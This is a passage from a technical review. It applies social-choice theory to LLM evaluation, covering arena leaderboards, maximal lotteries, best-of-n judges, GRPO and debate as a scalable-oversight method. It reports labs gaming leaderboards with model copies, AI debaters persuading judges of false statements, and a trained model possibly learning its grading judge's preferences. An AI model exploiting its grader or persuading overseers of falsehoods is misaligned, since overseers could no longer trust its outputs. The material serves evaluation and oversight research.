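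Arenas also change the pool by retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in votes. Newer models therefore face different opponents than older ones did, and this difference affects the ranking to the extent that the product rule fails.

### Having labs rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each lab submits a ranking of its own models. The arena fits scores as usual, then sets each model's score to the lowest fitted score among that model and the models its lab ranked above it.

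Suppose a lab had submitted the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B under this rule. If it had ranked the copy that scored 1052 first, both copies would have ended up with 1052. If it had ranked the other copy first, its best score would have been 1069. The lab's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, and it can't know in advance which copy will happen to score higher. A second copy therefore doesn't give the lab another chance at a high score, and the arena doesn't need to detect copies.

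For any small ε, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, no lab can gain more than ε by doing anything other than submitting each of its models once. A lab's gain is the increase in its expected share of the leaderboards it wants to win, weighted by their importance. This approximate guarantee holds whatever rankings the labs submit.

But the guarantee requires many votes, and copying brings the largest gains when votes are scarce. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the guarantee for leaderboards with few votes, which need the remedy most. In the simulations, copies brought almost no gain on average, although a few models still rose by up to two places through the new competitor effect.

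The simulated rankings also became more accurate, even when labs made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models. But a lab may have a reason to misreport its ranking. If its open-weight model could win the open-weight leaderboard, the lab might rank it above a stronger closed model, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't lower the open-weight model's score. Correcting scores separately on each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

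A lab could also submit copies one after another, ranking each new copy above the previous ones until one got a high score. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank limits the benefit of luck but assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, while the weighted loss corrects for unequal numbers of similar answers but assumes that the win rates are accurate. An arena could have both problems, since votes between related models are more decisive than their scores imply.

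### Choosing an answer by lottery

Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, does not score each answer. It is a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers such that no answer or mixture of answers beats it in more than half of the votes, counting ties as half a win. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always chooses it. In the first example, that answer is B, with or without G.

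If majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery mixes several answers. With Procaccia and colleagues' three groups, it chooses a 42% of the time, c 42% and b 15%. Adding an exact copy of c leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged, and the two copies share c's 42%.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with one that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers then train the language model to win as often as possible against the strongest opposing model. *Jackpot* proves that the result is a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a limited set of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

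They tested one such method, self-play preference optimisation, on their colour example. During training, the language model writes several answers, and the method rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. This reward is a Borda score computed over the model's own current answers. Green loses most of its comparisons, so the model produces it less often as training continues. Once green makes up less than 20% of the answers, blue has a higher average than red.

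The trained model answered blue almost every time, whether or not the data included green. When the population's majority preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time. Standard reward training produced green almost every time, although nothing in the votes favoured green over the other two.

### Which independence a lottery satisfies

The *Jackpot* paper says that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is true for a version of Arrow's independence in work by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which concerns preferences between lotteries. In this version, how the group ranks lotteries over any subset of the answers depends only on how its members rank those same lotteries. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, Brandl and Brandt proved that only one rule satisfies this condition, treats everyone equally and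 respects unanimous preferences. This rule ranks the maximal lottery first.

But this condition does not keep the odds between two answers constant. In the colour cycle, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, each by two votes to one. The lottery chooses each colour with probability one third. Without green, it always chooses blue. Adding green therefore raises red's probability from zero to one third, which violates both Luce independence and regularity.

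The definition implies that the current lottery stays maximal if a new answer wins no more than half of its votes against that lottery. G loses to B, so adding G changes nothing. An exact copy of an answer that the lottery sometimes chooses wins exactly half, so adding the copy also leaves the lottery maximal.

Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose answer B beats answer A in 50.1% of votes, so the lottery always chooses B. Someone then adds a rewording of A that beats both A and B in 50.1% of votes. The lottery now always chooses the rewording, although its share of votes against B is only 0.2 percentage points higher than A's.

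In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which makes such changes gradual. At the solution, each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(W(y)/τ),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, W(y) is its win rate against the trained model and τ is the strength of the penalty. With a τ of 0.1, an extra 0.2 percentage points in the win rate raises an answer's odds by only about 2%. The penalty also keeps the trained model closer to the original, including any habits that people dislike.

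### What a majority can leave out

A maximal lottery can ignore a large minority's preferences. In the first example, it always chooses B, which 40% of people rank last, while the Borda rule chooses R, which nobody ranks last. Pairwise votes don't show how strongly the minority dislikes B.

Procaccia and colleagues describe two very different populations in which b wins two-thirds of the votes against a. In one, everyone prefers b at odds of 2 to 1. In the other, half the people might prefer b at 100 to 1 and the other half prefer a at about 1.9 to 1. The win rate is the same in both, so no method can recover people's average rewards from the votes alone.

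Methods can still differ in their worst-case performance. Halpern and colleagues report a comparison by Gölz and colleagues, who assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and annotators whose log-odds are η times the difference in reward. They divided the highest possible average reward by the average reward each method achieves. For large η, the worst-case ratio is at least about η for Bradley–Terry reward training and at most about η/2 for maximal lotteries. No method that sees only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio. This is a good argument for Nash learning when developers know little about how strongly people feel, but it doesn't show that Nash learning does better on typical prompts.

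A lottery is also less useful than a score for some purposes. It gives probabilities for choosing among answers to one prompt, but no score that a developer can compare with a threshold. Arena visitors usually want an ordered list, and a lottery may give most models a probability of zero, which leaves those models unordered.

Haghtalab and colleagues consider whether the top places in such lists serve different groups of users. In their six-model example, the top three were the three models that 40% of users liked least. Near-copies of a popular model could make this worse, because they tend to have similar scores and may fill several of the top places. Haghtalab and colleagues cite research on proportional rankings, which aim to give each group a share of the top places in proportion to its size. Their two populations produce identical pairwise win rates, so an arena would need more information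 about individual users to tell which groups exist.

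## Choosing one answer from many samples

A best-of-n pick may depend on the other samples if that makes it more accurate, but no rule can choose a good answer that isn't among the samples. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a bound on how many samples are enough. If 10% of a model's answers are good, about 30 samples will include a good one 95% of the time, but the selection rule still has to pick it.

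### Six selection rules

A judge can score samples one at a time (pointwise), compare them two at a time (pairwise) or evaluate them all in one prompt (listwise). The table applies to a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Judge calls for 8 samples | Can removing a loser change the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pointwise score | The sample with the highest score wins | 8 | No, apart from random tie-breaks |
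| Majority vote | The most common final answer wins | 0 | No, but rewording a loser can |
| Knockout tournament | The winner of each match advances | 7 | Yes, unless one sample beats all the others |
| Round robin | Every pair meets, and the most wins decide | 28 | Yes, unless one sample beats all the others |
| Bradley–Terry on sampled comparisons | Each sample meets a few others, and the highest fitted score wins | 16, with four opponents each | Yes, even if one sample would beat all the others |
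| Listwise prompt | The judge names the best of the list | 1 | Yes, because the judge sees a different list |

A sample that beats every other sample wins any knockout bracket and any round robin. If only some pairs are compared, though, it may meet only weak opponents and rank below a sample that beat stronger ones. Removing a losing sample also removes its comparisons, which can change the order of the remaining samples. Even if every pair is compared many times, the fitted scores follow average win rates, which depend on which samples are in the pool.

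### Two spellings of one answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question is one half. Of ten samples, four give 2/3, three give 1/2 and three give 0.5. A majority vote that counts 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers returns 2/3. Merging them makes the count 6 to 4 for the correct answer.

Removing losing answers doesn't reveal this error. Deleting a sample also deletes its vote, so 2/3 stays ahead even without the three samples with the answer 0.5. To find vote splitting here, a checker has to rewrite the answers in another form and recount the votes.

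Numerical answers are easy to match by converting fractions to decimals, but a judge has to decide whether two paragraphs give the same answer. If the judge groups answers together too readily, wrong answers may count toward the total for a right one.

The number of copies of an answer also matters under other rules. If a pointwise judge gives all ten samples the same score, a random tie-break returns the answer "one half" 60% of the time, because six of the samples gave it. Favoring the more common answer helps only if agreement among samples is a sign of correctness. On a chess task in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), the most common of GPT-5.2's eight answers was correct on 52.7% of problems, while a single sample was correct on 57.3%.

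### Three samples in a cycle

Guan and Du's own method is a knockout tournament in which several model judges vote on each match. Each judge considers one aspect of the solutions, such as logic or factual accuracy. Suppose one judge ranks three solutions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With three solutions, one skips the first match.

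| First match | Skips the first match | Wins the first match | Wins the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | A | C |
| A against C | B | C | B |
| B against C | A | B | A |

The solution that skips the first match always wins, so the bracket determines the winner. Removing a losing solution can also change the winner. In the first row, C wins, but without A, C would meet B and lose. In a round robin, each solution wins once, so all three tie.

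Each judge in this example has a consistent ranking, but their combined votes form a cycle. Guan and Du checked the judges separately and found that 89 to 98% of triples were consistent, so their result doesn't show how often combined votes form cycles. Eight solutions form 56 triples, so a judge consistent on 95% of them is inconsistent on about three per problem.

The bracket had a modest effect on average accuracy. Across five random brackets, accuracy with GPT-5.2's samples ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% on the chess task and from 80.7% to 84.0% on competition mathematics. Average accuracy can stay steady even when different samples win on individual problems, either because several samples are correct or because gains on some problems offset losses on others.

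On the chess task, a full round robin chose a correct answer on 75.7% of problems, compared with 70.0% for the knockout. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 80% of problems, which is the most any selection method could achieve. The knockout therefore achieved about 56% of the possible improvement over taking a single sample, and the round robin achieved about 81% with four times as many matches.

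### Evidence for scoring and for comparing

Pointwise scores don't depend on the other samples, but they often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset included a reference quality score for each answer. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible gain, where 0% is a random choice and 100% is always choosing the best answer.

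GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of this came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, so many answers were chosen by random tie-break.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where GPT-5 had separately scored two answers equally but their reference scores differed, it now chose the better one 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers to which it had given the same score.

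This advantage did not reliably extend to choosing among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain with a full round robin and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% with a round robin and 79.8% with separate scores. The round robins also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. However, comparing did better in an analysis of 3,741 prompts with incomplete sets of comparisons, where it achieved 51.3% of the gain and separate scores achieved 20.7%. GPT-5's separate scores achieved 79.8% in the 40-prompt test but about 21% in this analysis, so the two tests must differ in more than the selection rule.

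Detailed scoring can work better than comparison when the judge knows what to look for. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464 from 0 to 7. Their evaluator, ProofGrader, has o3 grade each proof five times using a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median grade.

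The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert grade of 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62, and using a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect gave 2.48. ProofGrader also beat a knockout and a round robin for every number of proofs tested. It used 80 gradings per problem, while one knockout takes 15 comparisons, so the knockout may have done worse partly because it used fewer judgments. The round robin did worse than ProofGrader despite using 120 comparisons.

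Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, report a large advantage for comparing programs with each other over judging each one alone. In their method, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs and compares each with four random others. The method then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, rewrites the better programs using criticism from the comparisons, and repeats the process. In a separate test on 500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, direct comparison identified the correct program in 86% of pairs, while judging each program alone gave the right verdict on both in 59%.

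That difference overstates the benefit for selection. The separate verdicts were right on 96.4% of correct programs and 62.2% of incorrect ones, so they favored the incorrect program in under 1% of pairs and gave both programs the same verdict in about 40%. Breaking those ties at random would have chosen the correct program about 79% of the time, much closer to 86%.

On the 64 hardest problems, the full method solved 50% and the best pointwise alternative solved 41%. Both methods also rewrote programs, but they did so differently, so the gap doesn't reflect selection alone. When choosing among the original 20 programs, Bradley–Terry selection found a correct one on 23% of problems. Pointwise selection found one on 26%, but it used seven times as many judgments.

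Comparison can also amplify a judge's mistakes. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects, the accuracy of Bradley–Terry selection fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of rewriting, while majority vote on the same samples improved by 3.1 points. The losses were concentrated in the humanities and other subjects where correctness is harder to judge, but each of these groups had ten questions or fewer.

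Guan and Du compared their tournament with majority vote, a reward model and separate yes-or-no approvals from the same aspect judges. The tournament gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.2 on competition mathematics, it was correct on 82.7% of problems and the approvals on 78.0%. Five yes-or-no judgments of each sample can produce only six different approval totals, so at least two of eight samples always tie.

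When Guan and Du replaced the aspect judges with five general judgments of which solution was better, accuracy on the same problems fell to 69.3%. This version did worse than the separate approvals in nine of the ten combinations they tested. Specific criteria therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice between scoring and comparing. ProofGrader's success with a marking scheme also fits this. The case for comparing is strongest when the alternative is a coarse score or a yes-or-no verdict. For example, Jev was less accurate when it was asked separate questions.

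### Training on groups of samples

Developers also use groups of samples to train models. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the group of answers to the same prompt. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula for the *advantage*, which sets the direction and strength of the update:

advantage = (reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If all rewards are equal, the advantage is zero. Suppose a group has three answers, and a reward model gives answer A 0.6 and answer B 0.5.

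| Reward of the third answer | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.39 | −0.98 |

A stays ahead of B in every group, but the gap between them changes, and training may encourage or discourage B depending on the third answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the expected update if each reward depends only on its own answer.

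Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the worse action when rewards vary from one attempt to the next. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compares a safe action that always earns 0 with a risky one that earns 1 in 90% of attempts and −20 in the rest. The risky action earns −1.1 on average. But in a group with one attempt at each, the better result gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are. The risky action gets the better result in 90% of these groups, so training favours it. In Yu's simulations, GRPO settled on the risky action in all 20 runs. Without the division, it chose the safe one.

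Some developers replace the reward with an answer's win rate against the other answers in its group. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses this round-robin score as a standard for judging tournament formats that need fewer comparisons, since the number of comparisons in a round robin grows with the square of the group size. Yu shows that win rates rank answers in order of quality if every answer has a fixed quality and the judge always prefers the better one.

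Otherwise, the order of two answers can depend on which others are in the group, because these win rates are Borda scores. In the earlier example with answers B, R and G, training would favour B over R in a group without G, but R over B if G is added.

Win rates within a group also always average one half, so training can't raise that average. They can't show whether the model is improving either, because an answer's opponents improve along with it. If developers add win rates to a quality score, the group's total reward depends only on quality, but GRPO still trains the model toward answers that beat the others. Gao and colleagues calculate that this effect has 8/7 of its intended weight in groups of eight.

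GRPO has the opposite problem with bonuses for answers that differ from the rest of their group. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for their distance from each other, so subtracting the group's mean removes it completely. Only 1/3 of the bonus's proper weight remains in groups of four, and 3/7 in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. GRPO with groups of two made the model concentrate on the majority's answer and increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49.

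Their alternative, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08. For groups of three or more, it removes each answer in turn and credits that answer with the resulting change in the group's average reward. This wouldn't help with pure win rates, because their average is one half with or without any given answer.

Comparisons may still be worth using in training if the judge is better at them. Yu found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing outcomes than when scoring them separately. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports, with points from repeated knockout tournaments among eight reports as the reward. After two passes through the data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1, compared with 50.7 for the best pointwise method and 50.6 for round-robin win rates.

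The tournament's advantage may be smaller than it appears here. Its score is the best from ten settings, whose scores ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear relation to the number of repeats. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the final reports, so the trained model may have learned that judge's preferences.

### A check before deployment

Before using a selection rule, developers can change the set of candidates and count how often the winner changes. For a knockout or round robin, they can have the judge compare every pair once and reuse the verdicts. With eight samples, 28 verdicts are enough to try all 315 possible brackets.

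1. Run the selection twice with fresh verdicts and the same candidates, to measure changes caused by random tie-breaks and inconsistent verdicts.
2. Remove one loser at a time and select again. A listwise judge needs a new call for each shortened list.
3. Add a paraphrase of the winner, then of the runner-up, then of a weak sample. If the winner's paraphrase wins, count the winner as unchanged. For majority vote, reword existing samples instead, because an added sample also adds a vote.
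4. Reshuffle the bracket, the order of the list or the sampled opponents.

Subtracting the rate in step 1 from the others gives the excess due to each change. With 400 prompts, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Some changes of winner are harmless because both answers may be correct, so for prompts with known answers, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should be counted separately.

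The test samples should be as similar to one another in quality as those the rule will choose from in use. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the same judge achieved 67.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.0%, although it was no better at choosing among the good answers.

The results suggest a different fix for each problem. If rewording changes the winner of a majority vote, merging equivalent answers should help. If the winner depends on the tournament bracket, the last four samples can be compared in a round robin, which takes only six matches. For tied pointwise scores, Landesberg tried rescoring only the top two answers when they were close. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0% and used 7.7 calls per prompt. Scoring every answer five times reached 51.4% but took 20 calls.

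## Judging debates between answers

In a debate, as in best-of-n selection, a judge chooses one of several answers, but the judge reads arguments for them first. Researchers usually pair the correct answer with one wrong answer that they picked in advance. They then report the judge's accuracy as a measure of how well debate works, although that accuracy also depends on which wrong answer they picked.

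Suppose a judge is right in 80% of debates between the correct answer and one wrong answer, and in 90% of debates between the correct answer and another wrong answer. Using these figures to predict a debate among all three answers requires assuming Luce independence. The odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 give the wrong answers strengths of 1/4 and 1/9, relative to 1 for the correct answer. The judge would then be right 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/9) of the time, or about 73%. If the wrong answers mostly took votes from each other, the true figure could be close to 80%. Two-answer debates that always include the correct answer can't test the assumption, because the wrong answers never face each other and the pairings therefore form no closed loops.

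### How researchers picked the wrong answer

Several experiments use QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for the correct option or one wrong option. Judges then had 90 seconds to read the arguments and search the passage.

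A wrong option qualified if at least three of five people answering under time pressure chose it, or if more than half of those who read the whole passage named it the best distractor, meaning the most tempting wrong option. About half of the options met both criteria.

| What judges saw | Chosen under time pressure only | Named by full readers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
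| Passage and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Judges were less accurate when only the full readers had picked the distractor. This accuracy gap was no larger with arguments than without them, so Parrish and colleagues doubt that these distractors were easier to argue for. The two criteria also selected different questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

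The option set may have affected the choices in the first column. When people chose among all four options, each of these distractors won at least three of five votes, so the correct option won at most two. Under Luce independence, the correct option would then get at most 40% of choices between it and the distractor, but judges who saw only the passage chose it 70% of the time. This isn't a clean test, because the judges had more time and because options selected for doing well in just five votes tend to do worse with new voters.

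The arguments did not improve accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding counter-arguments did not help either.

Later experiments hid the passage from the judges and used the wrong answer that people who had read the whole passage picked as the best distractor. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate each other. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

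Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without any arguments to 88%, and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. The researchers found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that using the best distractor (the most plausible wrong answer) made this less common. A weak distractor can therefore raise accuracy both because judges find it less plausible and because the model defending it may concede.

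### Human and model judges in 2026

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 100 true statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each one, they wrote a false statement of similar length and detail. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair over three rounds, with one copy arguing for each statement.

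The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones.

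Accuracy before the debate helps show how plausible the false statements were. In log-odds, people's gain of 16 percentage points is 0.66 and GPT-5.2's gain of less than 6 points is 0.52, so the two gains are closer than they are in percentage points. This comparison assumes that a debate moves the log-odds equally whether or not the false statement was plausible at first.

Each true statement faced only one false statement, so the study can't show how much the results depended on which false statement was used. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that fixed statements test average rather than worst-case performance. A debater free to choose which false statement to defend might find a more persuasive one.

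Other recent studies have the same limitation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged debates between a right and a wrong answer about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses 100 school mathematics problems with artificially generated wrong answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct, so nobody has to choose a rival answer. On a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, this method improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, but had no clear effect for the other two. The results still depend on which mistakes the first model makes.

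### One score per debater

Researchers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to rate the debaters. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of language models and fitted Elo ratings to their win rates. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers averaged the two win rates.

This averaging can break the product rule even if every debate follows the Elo formula. Suppose the debater with the correct answer has 4 to 1 odds of beating an equally skilled opponent. Debater X's greater skill triples the odds of beating Y, and Y's triples the odds of beating Z. X then beats Y in 92.3% of debates with the correct answer and 42.9% with the wrong one, for an average of 67.6%. Y has the same average against Z. Elo ratings fitted to these averages predict that X will beat Z 81.3% of the time, but X actually wins 83.3% on average.

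Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, which removes the error in this example. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, and that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

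The tournament's 40 pairings contain at least 21 independent loops, enough to test the product rule with the cyclic share. Instead, the researchers compared Elo with TrueSkill, another rating system, and found correlations of at least 0.989. Both systems assume that a single score can describe each debater's skill, so their agreement does not test that assumption.

The ratings also depended on the judge. Averaged over three model judges, the rating of one version of Claude 2.1 was 139 points above that of one version of GPT-3.5, which implies a 69% win rate. But when people judged debates between copies of the same model, the results for these two models were very similar.

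The researchers improved some debaters by sampling up to 32 arguments and choosing the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo scored each argument by judging it against a fixed reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." An argument's score therefore did not depend on the other samples, but the method assumes that the best argument against this reply will also be the best against a real opponent. In one example, two arguments had estimated win probabilities of 99.98% and 95%. Success against a reply this easy to beat may be a poor measure of how well an argument withstands criticism.

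*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes ratings for debate strategies and separate difficulty ratings for questions. If a question always comes with the same wrong answer, its difficulty rating reflects that answer as well as the question.

Co-Scientist, an AI system, uses Elo to rate the research hypotheses it generates. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), it judges the top-ranked hypotheses in debates of several rounds and the others in single-round comparisons, and it pairs similar hypotheses more often. Rating them all on one scale assumes that neither the format nor the similarity of two hypotheses changes the odds that one beats the other. The assumption about similarity fails for Arena votes between related models.

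### A harder rival or a context effect

A more tempting wrong answer lowers accuracy without violating Luce independence. A context effect, by contrast, changes the odds between two answers when someone argues for a third. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a strength of 6, a tempting wrong answer 4 and an implausible one 1.

| Answers debated | Correct | Tempting | Implausible | Odds of correct over tempting |
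|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and implausible | 86% | – | 14% | – |
| Correct and tempting | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| All three, Luce independence | 55% | 36% | 9% | 1.5 |
| All three, attraction effect | 48% | 42% | 10% | 1.14 |

Replacing the implausible answer with the tempting one lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points, and debating all three lowers it by another 5, but neither change violates the assumption. Only the last row violates it, because there the implausible answer makes the tempting one look better, and the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one fall by 0.27. An experiment that reported only accuracy could not separate this effect from the drop that adding an option ordinarily causes.

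### An experiment with three answers

A test for a context effect compares debates on the same question, with the same judge, with and without a third answer. Let A be the correct answer and B a wrong one that the judge finds about equally convincing. The third answer, C, can be unrelated to both, a near-copy of B, or a weaker version of B, such as B with an obvious mistake added.

Each debater writes an opening argument without seeing the others' arguments or mentioning how many answers there are. The same text can then appear in four formats.

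| Format | The judge reads | The judge can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Arguments for A and B | A or B |
| Padded pair | The same, plus neutral text as long as C's argument | A or B |
| C as background | Arguments for A, B and C | A or B |
| Triple | Arguments for A, B and C | A, B or C |

The outcome is the shift in the log-odds of A over B. Comparing the padded pair with the background format shows how reading C's argument affects the judge, and comparing the background format with the triple shows the effect of being able to choose C. Precautions such as balancing positions and repeating verdicts apply here, as in any added-option test.

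A near-copy of B should cause vote splitting only in the triple. If the judge chooses A over B 76% of the time, A's share in the triple should fall to 61% under Luce independence but stay at 76% if the near-copy takes votes only from B. In the background format, a second argument for nearly the same answer might make B more convincing and lower A's odds. A weaker version of B would also lower them if it made B look better by comparison.

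C, the near-copy of B, may be more convincing than B. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of a wrong label, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original in 25% of cases. The experiment should therefore include debates between A and C alone. Testing the product rule also requires debates between B and C, which are both wrong.

Fixed transcripts must omit rebuttals, since a debater who replies to C would change the text. Omitting them may make little difference with model judges. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit of debate, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. A second experiment could let all three debaters respond to one another. It would measure the total effect of adding C, but could not separate changes in the judge from changes in the arguments.

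Asking judges for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did, would reveal smaller shifts in judgment than asking only for a choice. They scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, which rewards honest estimates. Model judges' probabilities can be unreliable, though. Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident in a verdict but reversed it when the answers swapped places.

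If judges only choose an answer, and choose A in 76% of pair debates, about 250 independent verdicts per format can distinguish full vote splitting from Luce independence. Detecting a shift of 0.30 takes about 1,000 verdicts per format if C receives 10% of the choices. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts across four formats in their main test. Human judges remember questions, so each person should see a question in only one format.

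### What other judging tasks suggest

No published debate study appears to have made this comparison, so the best available evidence comes from judges who read answers or labels without a debate. Bakshi and colleagues found no clear shift within prompts in their three-answer experiment, but adding a paraphrase of a wrong label changed Jev's top choice on 15% of the banking messages, and on 31% of those where the two original labels were close.

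The effect of decoys is harder to predict. Valkanova and Yordanov found an attraction effect in hiring decisions and a less consistent effect from "phantom" decoys, which are unavailable candidates. An answer that its debater has conceded might act like a phantom decoy. Debate could strengthen the attraction effect, because opponents would point out how the weaker version is worse. It could also weaken the effect by giving the judge better reasons to choose between A and B.

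Vote splitting between near-copies is the most plausible problem, as it is with human annotators. Someone running debates among many answers can avoid it by merging near-copies first. Debating two answers at a time also prevents it, although the winner may then depend on the tournament bracket.

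## Fitting models that allow for similar options

Merging near-copies doesn't help when the goal is to measure the difference between them, as when a lab compares two versions of its own model. The alternative is to replace the Luce formula with a model in which the odds between two options can depend on which other options are available. Economists and psychologists have built several such models. Each can represent some failures of independence but not others, and most need data that pairwise votes don't provide.

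| Model | Similar options split votes | Attraction effect | Cycles in pairwise votes | Choices needed to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | Yes, within groups chosen in advance | No | No | Pairs, plus some triples to check it |
| Correlated probit | Yes, with any pattern of similarity | No | No | Pairs and triples |
| Mixed logit | Yes, if people's tastes differ | No | Yes | Triples, or several choices per person |
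| Context-dependent utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Option sets of at least two sizes |
| General preference model | Makes no prediction | Makes no prediction | Yes | Pairs |

The first three models assume that each chooser takes the option with the highest value at that moment, and that adding an option does not change the values of the others. They therefore satisfy regularity and cannot produce an attraction effect.

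### Nested logit

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the softmax from independence as a rule for how an agent should choose, and concludes that the rule suits unrelated actions but fails for similar or correlated ones. The *nested logit* keeps the softmax and puts similar options into groups, called nests. Let G be the sum of e^(u/λ) over the options in a group that are on offer. The model multiplies two shares:

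P(A, S) = [e^(u(A)/λ) / G for A's group] × [G^λ for A's group / the sum of G^λ over all groups].

The first bracket is A's share within its group, and the second is the group's share of all choices. λ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between groups. When λ is 1, the model is the Luce formula. As λ falls towards 0, the options in a group become perfect substitutes.

Suppose A, B and B2 are equally good, and B and B2 share a group. Then G is 2 for their group and 1 for A's, so A's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ).

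| λ | A | B | B2 | Log-odds shift of A over B when B2 arrives |
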